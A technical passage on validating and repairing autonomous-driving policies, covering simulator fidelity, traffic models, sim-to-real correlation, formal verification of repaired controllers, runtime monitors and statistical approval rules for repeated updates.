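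Road users controlled by a learned model can respond to vehicles on all sides. *nuPlan-R* ranks nearby vehicles by distance, relative speed and heading. A diffusion model moves the highest-ranked ones, and the rest replay their recordings. In 8-second simulations of Test14-hard, the tested vehicle's collision rate was 1.45% with learned traffic, 2.33% with rule-driven traffic and 1.53% with log replay. About 4.8% of the learned vehicles left the drivable area, compared with 4.4% of the recorded ones, so many of these cases may come from imprecise maps or real manoeuvres.

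3D Gaussian splatting is a common technique for simulating camera images. It represents a scene as many small translucent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Software adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones, and can then render the scene from a new camera position. *World Engine* (2026), a system for finding and repairing failures, stores moving objects separately from the background, so engineers can change a car's path without rebuilding the street.

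The generative world model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) produces new video 8 frames at a time for one camera, or 16 for four cameras. At 30 frames a second, 16 frames cover about half a second. The surrounding simulator fixes the vehicle's path for that time, so at 15 m/s the vehicle travels 8 metres before new images can change its course. This makes it hard to test a repair that makes the vehicle brake a few tenths of a second earlier.

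The images also become less realistic during a run. The statistical distance between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first 5 seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last 5. This score measures appearance, so it doesn't show how often the video puts a pedestrian in the wrong place.

### When the repaired policy leaves the recorded path

A repair changes what the vehicle does shortly before the failure. The simulated drive therefore departs from the recording at the moments the engineers want to test, and the simulator has to generate other road users' reactions and the camera images instead of replaying them.

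Suppose a recorded car follows 15 metres behind the tested vehicle, both at a steady 15 m/s. The repaired policy now brakes at 4 m/s² for a hazard that the deployed checkpoint ignored. In log replay, the follower keeps its recorded speed and hits the tested vehicle after about 2.7 seconds. An IDM follower starts braking at once and may avoid the collision, but a real driver might react a second late. Neither simulation shows how often real drivers would stop in time.

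Rear collisions can account for most of the difference between two policies. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares two driving policies in 574 reconstructed scenes and reports that the newer one reduced the collision rate from 6.9% to 4.2%. Fewer rear collisions accounted for 2.3 points of that 2.7-point improvement, and these collisions depend heavily on how the vehicle behind behaves. Frontal collisions fell only from 1.0% to 0.9%, a difference of about one scene.

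The cameras pose a similar problem. If the repaired policy moves the car a metre to the left to pass a parked van, the cameras can see further behind the van than they did on the original drive. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) notes that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original. A generative model can fill the gap with plausible pavement, but the recording doesn't show whether a child was standing there.

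Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much reconstructed images affect a camera-based planner trained only on real ones. When they rendered scenes from the original camera positions, the planner's accuracy at labelling roads, pavements and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they rendered scenes from displaced positions, labelling accuracy was almost unchanged at 36.9, but the driving score fell to 44.2. They conclude that being off the usual path caused most of the further drop in driving score. This is plausible, but they had no real photographs from the displaced positions for comparison, and they had discarded reconstructions of low visual quality.

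### How traffic models change the ranking

The choice of traffic model can reverse a comparison between planners. *nuPlan-R* reports these scores on Test14-hard:

| Driver of the tested vehicle | Rule-driven traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based planner) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 |

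PDM-Closed has the highest of these four scores in rule-driven traffic and the lowest in learned traffic. It uses IDM in its planning, and the researchers suggest that rule-based planners benefit from such simplified traffic. The scores for the human drive support this explanation. In rule-driven traffic, PDM-Closed beats a drive that people completed on the road, which is odd for a rule-based planner, but it does not in learned traffic.

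But the learned traffic may favour the human drive, because most of the other vehicles replay the same recording. The researchers compared the learned traffic with recorded traffic, but not the planners' scores with results on the road. Since the two rankings are reversed, at least one of them is wrong for real traffic, but these results don't establish which.

### How a policy learns the simulator's errors

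Training in a simulator rewards whatever works there. If simulated cars always brake for a vehicle merging ahead of them, a policy trained by reward can learn to cut in with gaps that human drivers would not accept. A camera-based policy may also learn to rely on rendering faults. The rendered images tend to blur when the vehicle leaves the recorded path, so the policy could learn to steer away from blur, which it will not see on a real road.

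*World Engine* limits this risk by mixing real driving into training and penalising drift from the original policy. It can also turn one failure into hundreds of variations, in which other vehicles replay recorded driving, follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) or respond using a learned model, so a trick that works against only one kind of traffic earns less reward. The policy can still learn to exploit a fault common to all the variations, such as an unrealistic model of tyre grip.

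The same problem arises when one scoring rule is used both to choose the corrections and to evaluate the result. Suppose a rule's score for a path is the path's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring path out of 100 will score about 3.5 above average. Half of that is error, so its true quality is about 1.8 above average. Engineers who evaluate the path with the same rule will measure an improvement of about 3.5, while a second rule with independent errors would give about 1.8.

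Thresholds have a similar effect. If the rule accepts any time to collision above 1 second, training does not favor 3 seconds over 1.1. A test with the same threshold would pass the resulting policy, while one that required 2 seconds would reveal its small safety margins. R²LPL is open to this objection because the rules behind its corrections resemble the benchmark's score.

The leaderboard that Cao and colleagues run has a related weakness, because its score takes its name and basic design from the Predictive Driver Model, the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed. Despite poor comfort, PDM-Closed leads with 56.6, ahead of the best camera-based planner at 54.5. The shared design may explain only part of this lead, since PDM-Closed also uses exact object positions. The score also doesn't count a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one, which Cao and colleagues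 acknowledge could hide real failures.

Engineers can keep one scoring rule and one traffic model out of training and use them only for the final test. Waymo uses a separate evaluation system, the Critic, to stress-test its driver. A separate evaluator helps only if its errors differ from those of the simulator and reward used in training.

### RADIUM's transfer to a small car

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, showed that a repair made in simulation could carry over to a physical vehicle. Their method alternates between looking for failures and looking for policies that avoid them. Write θ for the policy's weights, φ for the situation, J for the cost of a drive and J* for the cost at which it counts as a failure. The method samples situations and policies in proportion to these weights:

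Weight of a situation = p₀(φ) × exp(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊)

Weight of a policy = p₀(θ) × exp(−average of [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊)

The bracket [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and levels off when x is negative. The first formula gives more weight to situations that are both likely and costly. In the second, p₀(θ) gives more weight to policies close to the original, and the average covers the failures found so far. Sampling finds more varied failures than searching for the single worst one. Because old failures become irrelevant as the policy changes, the method searches for new ones in every round.

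The policy had to overtake two other vehicles, whose actions varied. It combined a planned path, a controller that avoided rear-end collisions and a neural network that controlled steering and acceleration using depth-camera images. The researchers repaired the policy in a simulator they had written, then tested the original and repaired versions on a one-tenth-scale car.

| | Failures in 1,000 simulated trials | Failures in 20 physical trials |
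|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 4.4% | 25% (5 trials) |
| Repaired policy | 0.6% | 5% (1 trial) |

The simulator predicted the direction of the change but underestimated how often the original policy failed. If the true failure rate were 4.4%, the chance of at least 5 failures in 20 trials would be about 1 in 700. The drop from 5 failures to 1 could be due to chance. Even if both policies faced the same 20 situations and the repair caused no new failures, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125.

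A small car also stops in a much shorter distance relative to its length. A full-size car braking at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s needs about 14 metres, or three times its length. A tenth-scale car braking equally hard from a tenth of that speed needs 14 centimetres, about a third of its length. Depth images are easier to simulate than ordinary photographs because they omit colour and lighting. The experiment had no public traffic, and it measured failures in one task, not whether the policy kept its other skills. In the simulated version, the repaired policy avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre, so some of the gain may come from greater caution.

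Dawson and colleagues note that the method cannot predict failures missing from the simulator, such as a loose cable or lost data.

### Measured agreement between simulation and reality

Cao and colleagues developed pseudo-simulation to approximate closed-loop tests with less computation. The policy first plans 4 seconds ahead from a real recording. It then plans again from images rendered in advance at positions around the point the human driver reached, up to 2 metres to either side. The final score is:

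Score = s₁ × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²)

Here s₁ is the score of the first plan, sᵢ is the score from rendered position i, and dᵢ is the distance from that position to the first plan's endpoint. σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, so the states the policy is most likely to reach count most. Each scenario requires about 13 plans, compared with 80 in an 8-second closed-loop simulation, but reconstructing each scene takes one to two hours.

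The table compares the simulator's accuracy with results from other simulators. The robot-arm result is from *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026).

| Simulated test | Compared with | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-simulation | nuPlan closed-loop simulation | 83 planners | 0.89 |
| Reconstructed road scenes, in *Sim2Val* | Real drives | 138 junction events and 75 bends | Above 0.9 |
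| Simulated four-legged robot, in *Sim2Val* | Real robot | 200 paired trials | 0.07 |
| Learned simulator for robot arms | Real robot arms | 20 starting positions in each of four tasks | Strongly positive |

The 0.89 correlation measures agreement between two simulations, and the researchers do not claim that it extends to real driving. A single-stage test without the displaced positions already reached 0.83. Both simulations use IDM traffic, so errors in that traffic may not lower the correlation. The 83 planners also read exact object positions instead of camera images, so the correlation doesn't test the rendering.

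A high correlation across very different planners also does not mean that the test can distinguish a deployed checkpoint from its repair. Suppose the planners' closed-loop scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With a correlation of 0.89, the test's predictions of those scores would typically be off by about 9 points (20 × √(1 − 0.89²)). Errors for two versions of the same policy may partly cancel, but the remaining error could easily hide a gain of 2 or 3 points.

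*Sim2Val* offers the best comparison with real roads. Its researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, used an internal simulator to measure the distance to the nearest vehicle and from the lane centre. At junctions, the simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Combining 138 real events with further simulations gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real events alone. However, the same policy drove in both the real and simulated runs, so the simulated vehicle probably stayed close to its recorded path, which a repaired policy would not do. The result also concerns averages, not rare collisions.

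In the robot-arm experiments, policies scored slightly higher in simulation than on the real robot. The researchers expect a policy that does substantially better in simulation to do better on the real robot too. With 20 trials, the standard error of a success rate can reach 11 percentage points, so these results can't be used to judge small repairs.

Companies have also reported good results from their own simulators. The British company Wayve says early studies with its GAIA-3 world model closely mirror real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, but this is hard to assess without a correlation or sample size. Waymo says its world model generates realistic camera and lidar data, but gives no figures for agreement with road results.

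*World Engine* reports up to 45.5% fewer collisions for a production driving system, based on more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, and no disengagements in a 200-kilometre road test. By the rule of three, that road result is compatible with a disengagement rate as high as one every 67 kilometres, so it can't confirm the size of the simulated improvement.

Comparisons by researchers with no connection to the simulator are much rarer. *Cam2Sim* (2026), written by the developers of a reconstruction method, compared a real urban drive with two simulated versions, one with camera images from ordinary computer graphics and the other with reconstructed images. A single route is too little to establish how well either version would match other drives. Across several simulated towns, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a weaker correlation between open-loop errors and closed-loop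 driving than earlier work had. Giving more weight to errors where the policy was uncertain raised the correlation by 13%, and the researchers also checked this measure on a small physical platform.

### Validating a simulator for one kind of failure

Engineers can test a particular repair in a simulator that isn't accurate for all driving. Suppose the deployed checkpoint brakes too late when a car cuts in. The engineers can stage cut-ins on a test track, rebuild each one in the simulator and run the same policy in both. They then compare when the vehicle braked, how small the gap became and whether the vehicle passed the test.

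The most dangerous disagreement is a false pass, where the policy passes in simulation but fails on the track. If the policy passes 60 cut-in tests in simulation and then passes all 60 on the track, the false-pass rate for similar cut-ins is probably below 5%. The tests need to include enough near-failures, because almost any simulator will correctly predict a pass when the other car leaves plenty of room.

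An average can hide errors that cancel out. If a policy succeeds in 80% of real tests at night and 40% in rain, a simulator that gives 40% at night and 80% in rain will match the real average even though both of its rates are off by 40 points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot policies, therefore compares success rates separately for each kind of change. It also checks whether the simulator ranks policies in the same order as real tests.

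When simulation and track disagree, engineers can look for the cause by changing one component at a time. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* replaces only the image generator and keeps the traffic, physics and starting state fixed. If the policy then drives differently, the images caused the difference. Similar driving with two image generators would not show that either matches the road, since both may omit the same detail.

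The engineers have to repeat the validation when a repair takes the vehicle into new states. Suppose the deployed checkpoint brakes in its lane and leaves a gap of 2.0 metres in simulation and 1.8 on the track. The repaired policy brakes and swerves. The simulator overestimates tyre grip during this manoeuvre, so the gap grows to 2.6 metres in simulation, although it shrinks to 1.5 on the track.

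*Sim2Val* leaves the case of a changing policy to future work. In the meantime, engineers can record the ranges of speed, braking force and sideways movement that the track tests covered, and flag every simulated run in which the repaired policy goes outside them. Those runs need new track tests with the repaired policy. If it fails one and the engineers retrain it on that failure, they need fresh track tests for the next version.

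## Proving that a repair preserves earlier behaviour

A proof can cover every starting state in a region, while a test covers only one. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) describes a simulated car that completed 1,000 rollouts without a violation. The verifier, a program that tries to prove safety, still found a possible violation after three steps. This may have been a rare failure that the rollouts missed or a result of the verifier's approximations.

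### How a verifier can reject a safe region

A verifier checks a whole box of starting states at once, because it can't simulate infinitely many states one at a time. It computes a second box large enough to contain every state the vehicle could reach one step later, then repeats the calculation for each further step. If no box touches an unsafe state, every drive that starts in the first box is safe.

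Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never passes a region containing a failure. It is also incomplete, so it may reject a safe region because the boxes include states the vehicle can't reach.

Suppose an obstacle is 10 to 20 metres ahead, and the policy always covers half the remaining distance in the next step. The new gap is then 5 to 10 metres, which satisfies a rule requiring a gap of at least 2 metres. A simple verifier bounds the old gap (10 to 20 metres) and the distance travelled (5 to 10 metres) separately. It subtracts the longest distance from the smallest gap, gets zero and rejects the region. Those two values can't occur together, because the vehicle travels 10 metres only when the old gap is 20 metres.

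Splitting the region in two lets both halves pass the check. From a starting distance of 10 to 15 metres, the vehicle travels at most 7.5 metres, leaving at least 2.5. From 15 to 20 metres, it leaves at least 5. But the number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten slices per variable make 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six.

### How ISAR repairs a controller

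Lu and colleagues use a sound but incomplete verifier in Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), their algorithm for repairing as many failures as possible without regressions:

1. Divide the starting states into small regions and run the verifier on each. Protect the regions it proves.
2. Simulate 100 random starting states in each region, and mark the region for repair if any of them fails.
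3. Take the marked region with the best average score and change the weights at random to improve it. Reject any change that makes a sampled state in a protected region fail.
4. Protect every region whose 100 samples now succeed, and return to step 3 until no marked regions remain or progress stalls.
5. Run the verifier on all regions again.

The score is the robustness, the margin by which a rollout succeeds or fails. One of their test vehicles, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipe, must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for 30 seconds. A run that ranges from 14 to 30 metres has a robustness of 4, and one that comes as close as 9 metres has a robustness of −1. ISAR tries to maximise:

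Energy = average robustness in the region under repair + λ × average log(robustness) in the protected regions

The logarithm penalises protected runs that come close to failing. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a margin of 1 metre contributes 0 to the average, 0.1 metres contributes −2.3, and 0.01 metres contributes −4.6.

Simulated annealing adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the change if the energy rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the energy too, which helps the search escape a solution that no small step can improve. The standard probability of keeping a fall of size d is exp(−d/τ). The temperature τ starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per iteration, so a fall of 0.1 has a 90% chance of being kept at the start and a 27% chance after 50 iterations. The check on protected samples applies whether the energy rises or falls.

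### What ISAR repaired and what it lost

Both test controllers were tiny neural networks. The underwater vehicle's had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, or about 1,200 weights. The Mountain Car controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, or about 340 weights. Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a car must get from a valley to a hilltop, here within 110 seconds.

| | Regions proved | No failure found, not proved | Failure found | Failing regions repaired | Proved regions lost |
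|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Underwater vehicle, before** | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Annealing without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 9 |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 0 |
| **Mountain Car, before** | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Annealing without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 (36.1%) | 29 |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 (23.5%) | 0 |

ISAR kept every proved region in both tasks. With this protection, it made as many repairs as without it for the underwater vehicle, but 66 fewer for Mountain Car. Gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the energy fastest, found no acceptable change in either task.

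A region counts as repaired when all 100 of its samples succeed, even without a proof. By the rule of three, up to 3% of its starting states could still fail. For the underwater vehicle, ISAR repaired 730 regions, but the number of proved regions rose by only 32.

The guarantee against regressions covers only the regions proved before the repair, which were 141 of 2,000 for the underwater vehicle. Other regions can regress, as some did in Mountain Car. ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions there, which should have left 400, but 410 were failing afterwards. Ten regions that had passed all their samples must therefore have started to fail. No proved region was lost, so these ten were among the 11 that had passed their samples without a proof. ISAR doesn't protect such regions, although adding them to the sampled check would take only a few more simulations.

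Verification took an average of 233 seconds per region for the underwater vehicle and 1,960 seconds for Mountain Car, where the runs are longer. One pass over all the regions therefore takes about 130 processor-hours for the underwater vehicle and 490 for Mountain Car, and ISAR needs two passes.

### Guarantees on single outputs

Other methods guarantee individual outputs of a repaired network. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, compute the smallest change to one layer that gives the required outputs, or prove that no such change exists.

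Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Changing a weight affects both how much a unit contributes and which inputs switch it on. This combination makes the smallest repair too hard to compute, so Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects. A frozen copy of the network determines which units are on, and the repair changes weights only in a second copy that computes the output. For a given input, the output then depends linearly on the changes to one layer, so linear programming can find the smallest repair to that layer.

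In their example, a small network outputs −0.5 for input 0.5 and −1 for input 1.5. The engineers want outputs between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If a, b and c are changes to three weights, the new outputs are:

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The smallest total change is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

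The method also repaired an image classifier with 727,626 weights. It corrected the network's answers on 752 difficult images in eight and a half minutes, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings, and took over an hour. The guarantee covers only the inputs in the specification, so a provable repair can still make the network worse on other inputs.

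Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can also repair infinitely many inputs along a line or in a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It repaired ten such slices in an aircraft collision-avoidance network in 21 seconds. The repaired network kept all 5,466 correct answers in a separate test set, while fine-tuning broke 650. However, the full safety rule covered five input variables, and the method could handle slices of at most two dimensions.

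Proving that a policy meets its specification on every input does not guarantee a safe drive. Suppose engineers prove that a policy brakes fully whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 14 metres to stop, so it can still hit the obstacle.

### Tracing a violation to an earlier decision

Making a whole drive provably safe may require changing a decision several steps before the violation. Kresse and colleagues' tool, ReachECO, can make such changes in controllers that divide the state space into small cells and use one fixed action in each. When the verifier finds a possible violation, ReachECO searches for a safer action at that step. If there is none, it goes back a step and searches for a safe sequence that is one action longer. It then stores the new actions as patches for individual cells, so the controller's output stays exactly the same in all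 other cells.

In tests of cruise control behind a vehicle moving at constant speed, ReachECO repaired five controllers in an average of 19 seconds each, starting only from the definition of a collision. It changed about 13% of the cells. Because the set of reachable states had stopped growing, the verifier could then prove that none of the controllers would ever hit the vehicle ahead from the chosen starting states.

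When the researchers also supplied the boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning with the same information also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97%.

A drive that passes through a patched cell can still change from that point on. The proof rules out collisions but doesn't show that the vehicle completes every task it completed before the repair. In the cruise-control test, average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, though some individual drives may have got worse.

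### Reusing a proof after an update

After retraining, a proof about the old weights no longer applies. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that speeds up the new proof. It builds on verifiers that first try to bound a network's output over a region of inputs. If the bound is inconclusive, they split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU unit on and one with it off, and keep splitting until every case is settled.

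IVAN saves this tree of cases, removes the splits that helped little, and reuses the tree for the updated network. The cases cover every input whatever the new weights are, so IVAN only needs to recompute the bounds. In a small example, it needed three bound calculations instead of nine.

The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, a proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. But the updates in these tests only rounded the weights to lower precision, which changes a network less than many repairs would. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh proof on four of five networks. Changes of 2%, which they consider larger than those from typical fine-tuning, still gave speed-ups of 1.3 to 2.0 times.

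More recent methods also reuse earlier verification work, but few of them address retraining. *MUC-G4* (2025) verifies a compressed network using combinations of unit states that were ruled out for the original. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times, but only for successive questions about the same network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies reusing partial proofs for related questions about one network. Its tool was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method, and the paper also identifies networks for which reuse is unlikely to save any time.

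Differential verification compares the old network f with the new network f′. For compressed networks, *SimCert* (2026) defines the aim as proving that |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in a region. This suits situations where a repair should change nothing. But small differences can add up during a drive. If two policies' accelerations differ by 0.1 m/s² and nothing corrects the difference, the vehicles will be 20 metres apart after 20 seconds.

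### Proving a range of weights in advance

Engineers can avoid a new proof after each update by proving beforehand that a range of weights is safe. Suppose a policy outputs wx, where x lies between 0 and 2, and the output must not exceed 5. Any weight w from 0 to 2.5 is then safe. If the deployed weight is 2, an update to 2.4 needs no new proof. If an update would raise the weight to 2.6, the software can set it to 2.5 instead.

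*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes an early version of this idea. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling search for the largest safe range in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker apply that method to reinforcement learning in *SafeAdapt* (2026).

In one SafeAdapt test, an agent that could cross a small grid without falling into holes had to learn a new layout. After ordinary training, it avoided the old layout's holes in 10% of runs on average. Elastic weight consolidation, which only penalises changes to important weights, raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. All three versions learned the new layout.

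SafeAdapt needs a complete list of the states in which some action is unsafe, which is practical for a small grid but not for a road. The deployed policy must already choose a safe action in every listed state, so engineers would have to omit the states where the failure they want to repair occurs. The safe range of weights may not include any that fix the failure.

### What blocks proofs for camera-driven policies

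Most of the proofs above cover networks of a few dozen to several thousand neurons, while some driving policies have billions of weights. In the worst case, the number of on-or-off combinations doubles with each added ReLU unit. Restricting a repair to a small adapter doesn't remove this problem, because the verifier still has to follow each input through the whole network.

Checking a policy that uses camera input also requires a model of what the camera would see. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that no equation gives the image for each vehicle position, so they train a small network to generate it. A wide range of positions then produces a wide range of possible images, which loosens the bounds on the policy's actions.

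*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a verification method tested on a simulated emergency-braking task. In the greyscale version, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states unresolved, neither proving them safe nor finding a failure. The new method resolved all of these. It also resolved over 80% of the states in the colour version, for which nobody had reported results before. The method's image generator allows for changes in conditions such as lighting, but the proof applies to a real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera would record.

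Longer drives make the bounds looser, because each step starts from the previous step's approximation. Longer drives also make repairs harder to find. In a larger version of the cruise-control test, ReachECO had to plan at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, there are about 285 billion sequences, so the researchers limited the search to full braking.

A proof also needs assumptions about other road users. Almost no policy is provably safe in dense traffic if a car in the next lane may swerve at any moment, but a proof that assumes other cars stay in their lanes doesn't cover a dangerous cut-in. ReachECO's cruise-control proof assumes that the vehicle ahead doesn't brake.

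There is also no complete formal description of safe driving. The underwater vehicle's task can be written as one inequality. For driving, engineers can formalise "do not collide" and "stay on the road", but it is much harder to specify how much room to give a cyclist who may wobble, or when to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. A policy could therefore satisfy every rule in the proof and still drive badly.

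### Whether a small verified monitor is enough

One could argue that engineers can verify a small monitor instead of the driving network. The monitor would check each action the network proposes and brake when necessary. Its proof wouldn't depend on the network's weights, so it would remain valid after every retraining. For a fleet with frequent updates, this would save far more work than reusing parts of old proofs.

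When the vehicle ahead is moving at constant speed, the monitor can be a single rule. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it must start braking when the gap falls to the closing speed squared divided by 16, which is 4 metres at a closing speed of 8 m/s. If measurements are exact and braking is immediate, this rule provably prevents a collision.

The proof fails if the car ahead brakes. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, 5 metres apart. The rule allows this gap because the closing speed is zero. The car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², and the policy doesn't react. The monitor intervenes after about 0.8 seconds, when the gap is 2.5 metres and the closing speed is 6.3 m/s. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays the same and they collide. A stricter rule could prevent this crash, but it would require larger gaps and intervene more often in normal traffic.

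A monitor, like any override, works only if the vehicle detects the danger. Using a learned monitor, such as Waymo's validation layer, instead of simple geometry brings back the problem of verifying a neural network.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider runtime monitors best suited to temporary hazards. For a lasting change such as a new fixed obstacle, they prefer to repair the safety proof around it and, if necessary, the policy. Their method succeeded for all five new obstacles in each of four simulated tasks. Where retraining from scratch also worked, the repair was on average 17.3 times as fast. The repaired policies lost 16.2% of their original reward.

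A monitor that prevents collisions doesn't preserve other driving skills. If an update makes the policy forget how to merge, the car may wait at the end of the slip road without breaking any safety rule. Anisimov and colleagues warn that runtime interventions can hide forgetting. Engineers can reduce this risk by counting the interventions when the old and new policies drive the same scenarios. If the monitor intervenes 12 times with the old policy and 40 times with the new one, the new policy relies on it more, even if neither crashes.

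## Repeated updates in cars, robots and drones

A fleet operator that finds new failures every week will want to repair its policy just as often. Engineers then start each update from the currently deployed policy and train on failures from its driving. Routine repair lets them correct what the last update broke. But a policy may also lose old corrections as it learns new ones, and small losses that look acceptable individually can add up.

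### How a small weekly risk adds up

Suppose each weekly update has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious regression that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such regression in a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41

With monthly updates, the chance would be about 11%. To keep the yearly chance at 5% with weekly updates, the operator would have to reduce the chance per update to about 0.1%.

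Real updates are unlikely to be independent. Regressions that share a cause, such as a gap in the tests, tend to cluster, so the chance of at least one in a year may be below 41%. The expected number is still about one every two years, but some years could have several.

An operator can limit the chance of a wrong approval over a whole year and divide that chance among the updates. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of approving at least one update that breaks more than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Each of the 52 tests then gets 1/52 of that 5%, and the calculation behind the rule of three gives ln(52/0.05) × 1,000, or about 6,950 clean scenarios per update instead of 3,000. Using new scenarios for every update would take about 360,000 a year.

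### Which earlier version to compare with

An operator that compares each update only with the deployed version can miss a slow decline. Suppose it approves any update whose pass rate is at most 0.5 percentage points below that of the deployed version. Ten updates that each lower the pass rate by 0.5 points would take it from 95% to 90%. If the operator compared every update with the original version instead, it would reject the second update.

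Counting regressions does not solve this, because once an update breaks a scenario, the next update is compared with a checkpoint that already fails it, and the failure no longer counts as a regression. An operator that allows two regressions per update could lose 104 scenarios in a year of weekly updates, and if each update also repaired two others, the pass rate would stay the same. A strict rule of no regressions prevents losses from building up on the tested scenarios if the results are deterministic, because each version passes everything the previous one passed.

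Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. They scored the software on the share of ill patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could lose up to 5 points on one measure if it improved on the other. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures switched roles with each update, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update with the last approved version consistently allowed the decline, while rules that compared it with every approved version kept the decline under control.

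A fixed reference has the opposite weakness: it doesn't account for later gains. If a policy has improved from 95% to 98%, comparing updates with the first version would still allow a fall to 94.5%. In a second simulation, where the proposed updates first improved and then alternately declined and improved, the rule based on the first version performed worst. Comparing updates with the last approved version gave the best average performance, partly because the individual tests were less strict. An operator therefore has reason to compare each update with both the deployed checkpoint and earlier versions, but each added comparison makes it harder for a good update to pass.

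Feng and colleagues also use an error budget that refills. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again after a set period. In one variant, an update that proves better than the current benchmark also adds to the budget. If the budget never refilled, the tests would eventually become too strict to approve many updates. The guarantee assumes that the patient population stays the same, and the equivalent assumption for driving fails when a fleet enters a new city.

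### Why a test set wears out

Suppose engineers test 20 candidate updates on the same 1,000 scenarios, and every candidate has a true pass rate of 95%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best candidate will score about 96.3% on average, although it is no better than the rest. This overestimate can be much larger if engineers see which scenarios failed, because they can then train on those scenarios and raise the score without improving the driving anywhere else.

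Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, give formulas for the size of test set that keeps such scores reliable. To measure one pass rate to within ε, with a chance δ of a larger error, engineers need n scenarios:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If engineers see whether each update passed before they train the next, the results influence what they test. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) points out that H pass-or-fail results can form 2ᴴ different histories, each of which could lead to a different policy. The test set has to be large enough for all of them, so δ/2ᴴ replaces δ in the formula. The table applies these formulas to a year of weekly updates, with ε at 1 percentage point and δ at 5% for the whole year.

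| Use of the test set | Scenarios to collect | Simulations to run |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| 52 updates on one set, with no results until the end | 38,200 | 2.0 million |
| 52 updates on one set, with only pass or fail after each | 199,000 | 10.3 million |
| A fresh set for each of 52 updates | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |

Reusing a hidden set requires a tenth as many scenarios but five times as many simulations. At the earlier illustrative cost of $4 per simulated hour, each weekly test would cost about $4,400 on the hidden set and $850 on a fresh one. Fresh scenarios may still cost more overall if engineers have to reconstruct each scene.

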